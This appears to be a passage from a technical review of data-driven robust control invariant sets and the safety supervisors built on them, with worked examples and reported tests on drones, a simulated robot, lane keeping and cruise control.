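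Their model has a nominal part, a constant error bound and an error bound that grows with the state. Every recorded step must be consistent with these bounds, which gives a linear inequality for the unknown parameters. Usually, many models satisfy all the inequalities. The algorithm then solves a series of linear programs to search for a model, a linear feedback rule and a polytope together, with the directions of the polytope's faces fixed in advance. One version expands a small set until it is invariant, but it may never finish. Another shrinks a known invariant set and always converges.

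The researchers recorded data from a detailed car simulator with 113 states and approximated it with a four-state model. The invariant set computed from this model had less than half the volume of one based on a nominal model fitted by least squares, the usual way to minimise prediction errors. The chosen model fitted the data worse, and its constant error bound for sideways speed was almost six times as large. A model that predicts well is therefore not necessarily the best for computing a small invariant set.

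*Data-Driven Computation of Robust Control Invariant Sets With Concurrent Model Selection* (Chen and Ozay, 2021) developed the approach further and demonstrated it in a lane-keeping experiment with an autonomous vehicle at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. Others also found advantages in combining the two tasks. In one example, *Data-driven synthesis of Robust Invariant Sets and Controllers* (2021) reports less conservative sets than a sequential approach produces. *Combined Learning of Linear Parameter-Varying Models and Robust Control Invariant Sets* (Mulagaleti and Bemporad, 2024) points out that if the model is estimated separately, there may be no controller that can enforce the constraints, and adds a term to the estimation to prevent this.

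New data may contradict a single chosen model, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their set has no guarantee in that case. *Direct Data-Driven Computation of Polytopic Robust Control Invariant Sets and State-Feedback Controllers* (2023) takes a more cautious approach, requiring invariance for every model that fits the data. If the noise bound and the general form of the model are correct, the true system is one of these models, so the guarantee applies to it. The drawback is that one set and one feedback rule must work for all of them.

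Ning (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Robust Positively Invariant Sets*, computes ellipsoids directly from noisy data, without constructing a set of models. The method also covers systems that have only partial, noisy measurements in operation, if engineers can record the full state beforehand, for example with motion-capture cameras in a laboratory. Ning fixes the feedback rule before computing the ellipsoid. This makes the optimisation problem easier, but Ning accepts that it may give a larger set than searching for both together.

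### Nonlinear systems

Adding functions of the state as new variables, an idea associated with Bernard Koopman, can extend linear methods to nonlinear systems. Suppose x₁⁺ = 0.9x₁ and x₂⁺ = 0.5x₂ + x₁². If z = x₁², then z⁺ = 0.81z and x₂⁺ = 0.5x₂ + z, so the system is linear in x₁, x₂ and z. Ozay, Liu, Balim and Aspeel applied this idea to systems with unknown dynamics in *Koopman-inspired Implicit Backward Reachable Sets for Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (2023). A backward reachable set contains the states from which a controller can steer the system to a given target, and each step of the standard iteration computes one.

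Few systems become linear as neatly as this one. *A Simulation Preorder for Koopman-like Lifted Control Systems* (2024) cites a paper by Liu, Ozay and Eduardo Sontag on systems for which suitable transformations do not exist. Those systems have several separate long-run behaviours, such as two different resting points.

In *Robust Data-Driven Invariant Sets for Nonlinear Systems*, Kiani and Lagoa (2025) keep the nonlinear model and assume that its building blocks, such as x₁² or x₁x₂, are known but their coefficients are not. If the noise has a known bound, the coefficients that fit the data form a polytope. They bound the nonlinear dynamics with convex functions and prove that checking the corners of this polytope is enough to guarantee invariance for every model in it. But the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of coefficients. A system with four states and ten building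 blocks has 40 coefficients, and even a box in 40 dimensions has about a trillion corners.

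## How do the sets become safety supervisors, and how did these perform?

An engineer can use an invariant set to build a supervisor that corrects any controller, even one with no safety guarantee of its own. In tests, supervisors built on these sets kept simulated cars, a simulated robot and two small drones within their limits. However, the robot's supervisor was far too slow for real-time use. The usual guarantee also ends once the state leaves the maximal invariant set.

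### The supervisor's optimisation problem

At each step, the other controller proposes an input ũ for the current state x. The supervisor then solves this problem:

minimise ‖u − ũ‖² over u and v, subject to
(x, u) is in the safe set, and
(Ax + Bu + Ed, v) is in the implicit set for every d

Here v is a planned sequence of inputs for the steps after this one. The solution is ũ if it satisfies the constraints, and otherwise the closest input that does. Because the constraints are linear, they only need to be checked at the corners of the disturbance bound. This makes the problem a quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly.

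This formulation makes the projection unnecessary, because the solver searches for a safe plan v together with u.

In the one-state example, x⁺ = 1.5x + u + d with |u| ≤ 10 and |d| ≤ 2, the maximal set is the interval from −16 to 16. Suppose x = 10 and the controller proposes an input of 3. The next state could be as high as 20, so the supervisor applies −1 instead, which keeps the next state between 12 and 16.

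If a solution exists now, one will also exist at the next step as long as the disturbances stay within their bound, because the supervisor can always continue with the plan v. In practice, the supervisor usually finds an input closer to the proposed one than the plan's input.

Because a single plan v has to work for every disturbance, the supervisor may reject some admissible inputs. Anevlavis and colleagues also give a version with a separate plan for each corner of the disturbance bound, which allows every admissible input but has more unknowns. With three inputs, six-step plans and eight corners, there would be 147 unknowns instead of 21.

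The guarantee also holds only if the system starts inside the set. If an engineer knows the starting state only roughly, a linear program can test whether one plan is safe for every state in a box of possible starting states.

### Tests on a drone, a robot and a car

Anevlavis and colleagues flew a Crazyflie 2.0, a small open-source quadrotor, among obstacles in a space 4 metres long, 4 metres wide and 1 metre high. The usual quadrotor model is nonlinear and has 12 states. A change of variables gives a linear model with nine states, which are the position, velocity and acceleration in each of three directions. Its input is jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes.

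The free space around obstacles is not a polytope, so the researchers covered it with overlapping boxes and computed an invariant set for each box. Projecting the sets took several seconds, but they could do it before the flight because they knew the layout in advance. The sets also overlapped, and where they did, the supervisor could choose which set to keep the drone in. This allowed the drone to move from box to box.

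The original controller followed a path that led through the obstacles. The supervisor steered the drone around them, with sharper manoeuvres than planned, and the drone reached the end point. The researchers describe one such flight and do not give the disturbance bound they used, so the method's reliability on real hardware is unclear.

The second test simulated a ground robot crossing an unknown area of 700 by 700 metres, which it mapped on the way using a laser scanner with a range of 100 metres. The safe set changed whenever the map did, so the supervisor constructed a new implicit set at every step. If the newest set offered no solution at the current state, the supervisor used the most recent one that did. Older sets remain valid only if the obstacles don't move, because then the known free space can only grow.

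Liu and Ozay (2021), in *Safe Online Planning in Unknown Nonconvex Environments with Implicit Controlled Invariant Sets*, explain how to handle the irregular free space. They describe it as a union of boxes and write box j as H_j x ≤ h_j. For each time k and each box j, they add a binary variable s_{k,j}, which is either 0 or 1, and require

H_j x_k ≤ h_j + (1 − s_{k,j})M for every k and j, and
s_{k,1} + s_{k,2} + … ≥ 1 for every k

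where x_k is the planned state at time k and M is a very large number. If s_{k,j} is 1, the state must be in box j at time k. If it is 0, the large number makes the inequality hold automatically. The second condition ensures that the state is in at least one box at each time.

The solver then has to search combinations of zeros and ones, which can take exponentially long. To limit the search, the researchers used only the ten largest free boxes around the robot. With six free steps and a cycle of four, there are 12 times to check, so there are about 120 binary variables. Liu and Ozay also describe a less restrictive version in which a plan may use its inputs in any order. With ten different inputs, there would be about a hundred times to check instead of 12.

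The robot was allowed to move at up to 5 metres per second along each axis. With the supervisor, it reached its target after 78.6 seconds without breaking any limit, whereas without the supervisor it broke its speed limit after 1.2 seconds. However, the robot needed a new input every 0.1 seconds, and each step took 2.87 seconds to compute on average, so the whole drive took about 38 minutes to compute. The model also had no disturbances, and the supervisor checked the limits only every 0.1 seconds, in which time the robot can move half a metre along each axis.

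Liu simulated lane keeping to find out how much worse a supervisor performs with an implicit set than with the maximal one. With a cycle of only two inputs, the car's path was almost the same as with the maximal set. With four free steps and a cycle of six, the steering commands were also very similar. But the disturbances were mild, with a curvature term of at most 0.015. In the lane-keeping test with reactive plans described earlier, repeating inputs failed at a bound of 0.03.

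### What happens outside the maximal set

Such a supervisor has no admissible input to choose from once the state is outside the maximal set. A system may start there, or an unexpectedly strong disturbance may push it there. The system might still stay safe, because real disturbances are rarely the worst possible ones at every step.

In *Opportunistic Safety Outside the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set*, Liu, Chen and colleagues therefore look for the input that can withstand as much of the disturbance set as possible. They consider smaller copies of this set, scaled by a factor α, that can lie anywhere inside the original. For each state, they find the largest α for which the controller can keep the system safe forever, provided that the disturbances stay within a suitably placed copy. The copy's position can vary from state to state.

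In the one-state example, the controller can withstand a fraction α of the disturbance range from any state with |x| ≤ 24 − 8α. At x = 20, the largest α is 0.5. The strongest input brings the next state to 20 + d, so the state doesn't grow if d is between −2 and 0, which is half of the disturbance range. At x = 24, only d = −2 prevents growth. Beyond 24, the system will break its limit regardless of the control inputs and disturbances.

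To compute α, the researchers split the disturbance into two parts. One part, u_d, determines where the copy lies, and the computation treats it as an additional input. The other part remains a disturbance. They also add α to the model as a state that never changes:

x⁺ = Ax + Bu + E(u_d + d), α⁺ = α

The maximal set of this larger system contains the answer for every α. During operation, a linear program finds the largest α for the current state, and a quadratic program then finds the closest suitable input. Inside the original maximal set, α is 1, so the usual guarantee still holds. Outside it, the system is guaranteed to stay safe only if the disturbances are as favourable as assumed. The extra state also makes the set harder to compute in advance.

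The researchers first tested this on a cruise-control model with two states, the distance and the relative speed between two cars. The distance had to stay between 10 and 20 metres. They chose ten groups of 1,000 starting states outside the maximal set. The largest α was between 0 and 0.1 in the first group, between 0.1 and 0.2 in the second, and so on. Each simulation ran for 500 steps with random disturbances.

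The researchers compared the new supervisor with the standard one and with a method by Li and colleagues that delays a violation for as long as possible in the worst case. If a supervisor had no input available, the original controller took over. All three supervisors assumed that the other car's acceleration would be at most 1. When it stayed within this bound, the new supervisor kept more cars safe than the other two in every group, and its cars stayed within the limits for longer on average. When the researchers raised the actual bound to 1.05, only the new supervisor kept any cars safe for all 500 steps.

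The results for lane keeping at 30 metres per second were similar. The researchers designed the supervisors assuming a curvature bound of 0.08, then simulated bounds of 0.08, 0.12 and 0.16. The new supervisor did better than the standard one at all three bounds, and even did better at 0.12 than the standard one did at 0.08.

Finally, the researchers flew a Crazyflie 2.1 drone through 24 waypoints that formed the letter M. Some waypoints were outside the safe region, so without a supervisor the drone would have left it. With normal measurements, both supervisors kept the drone inside. The researchers then added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the measurements, on positions limited to ±1. The standard supervisor failed, while the new one kept the drone inside. This is encouraging, but neither supervisor had a guarantee against such noise, and the researchers do not report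 how often each fails over repeated flights.

### Finding hard test cases

Invariant sets can also help engineers test controllers that have no supervisor. A simulated crash is weak evidence against a controller if no controller could have avoided it. *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases* (Chou, Sahin and colleagues, 2018) therefore starts its simulations from states in an invariant set, where safe inputs exist whatever the disturbance. Many of these states lie on the set's boundary, where the controller has the fewest safe choices.

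They also looked for difficult disturbances. They swapped the roles of input and disturbance and computed the states from which some disturbance can force a violation regardless of the input. From other states, they chose disturbances that pushed the car towards the edge of the safe set. In another series of tests, the car ahead braked as hard as the model allowed.

The tests covered three types of controller, each with several settings, and open-source driving software from the start-up Comma AI. Proportional controllers react to the current error, proportional-integral controllers also react to the accumulated error, and predictive controllers plan several steps ahead. In the cruise-control tests, the car had to stay at least 4 metres and 1.7 seconds behind the car ahead. The table shows selected results for tests that started on the boundary, with the car ahead braking.

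| Cruise controller | Runs that broke a limit | Runs that ended in a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional, lowest gain | 100% | 100% |
| Proportional, highest gain | 100% | 13% |
| Proportional-integral, lowest gains | 100% | 72% |
| Proportional-integral, highest gains | 100% | 29% |
| Predictive, 2 steps ahead | 100% | 17% |
| Predictive, 20 steps ahead | 29% | 13% |
| Comma AI | 48% | 0% |

The researchers had not tuned the first three types carefully, so the table is not a fair ranking of controller types. Comma AI's software had no collisions in the cruise-control tests, but it often followed too closely.

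Starting in the interior was sometimes harder than starting on the boundary. When the car ahead braked, the proportional-integral controller with the highest gains crashed in 40% of runs from the interior, compared with 29% from the boundary. Controllers given a larger initial gap often sped up first, which left them in a worse position later.

In the lane-keeping tests, Comma AI's software left the lane in less than 4% of runs but broke at least one limit, usually a comfort limit, in 87% to 99%. The researchers had changed one equation in the software to suit their simulator. Without this change, the car left the lane in every run with the hardest road profiles. They used a simplified car model and caution that the results may not reflect how the software performs on a real car. In the examples they plotted, a supervisor based on the invariant set prevented the failures.

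For comparison, Chou and colleagues ran S-TaLiRo, a tool that searches for failures at random. It found a failure of Comma AI's cruise control in 68% of its searches, but only 51% of the searches found one that started inside the invariant set, where failure was certainly avoidable. Their own approach is narrower because it covers only safety limits and requires a model for which a large invariant set can be computed.

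### Comparison with other safety filters

Liu and colleagues point out that several other safety methods depend on an invariant set. The methods differ mainly in how they describe the set and how much they compute during operation. All the guarantees in the table require the model and the disturbance bound to be correct.

| Filter | What it needs in advance | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant-set supervisor | A model and an explicit or implicit invariant set | Safety forever from any state in the set |
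| Barrier-function filter | A model and a valid barrier function | Safety forever from any state where the function is not negative |
| Predictive filter | A model and an invariant set in which plans can end | Safety forever if a first plan exists |
| Hamilton–Jacobi filter | A model, which may be nonlinear, and a safety value for each state, usually on a grid | Safety forever from states with a safe value, apart from numerical error |

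A barrier function h is positive inside the invariant set and zero on its boundary. In discrete time, the filter allows an input if

h(Ax + Bu + Ed) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x) for every d

where γ is a number above 0 and at most 1. In the one-state example, h(x) = 16 − |x| is a valid choice. At x = 10, γ = 1 allows inputs up to −1, exactly like the invariant-set supervisor. With γ = 0.5, the input must be −4 or lower, so the filter intervenes earlier and the state approaches the boundary more slowly.

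The function h = 32 − |x|, based on the safety limit itself, is not a valid barrier function because at x = 32 even the strongest input leaves the next state far above 32. Finding a valid one therefore involves the same difficulty as finding an invariant set.

Predictive filters can start with a small invariant set. At each step, they search for a plan that leads safely into this set, so they also cover states outside it. Longer plans cover more states but take longer to compute. The implicit method is similar, except that its plans end in a repeating cycle and it doesn't need a separate final set.

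Two of the 2026 methods described earlier could make the sets easier to obtain. A barrier-function filter could use the formulas that Cao and colleagues obtain from a language model. The grid method of Sonmez and colleagues is fast enough for a supervisor to recompute the set for a three-state system within a 0.1-second control step. However, the grid method would not work for a robot surrounded by obstacles, because a state smaller than a safe one may be unsafe.
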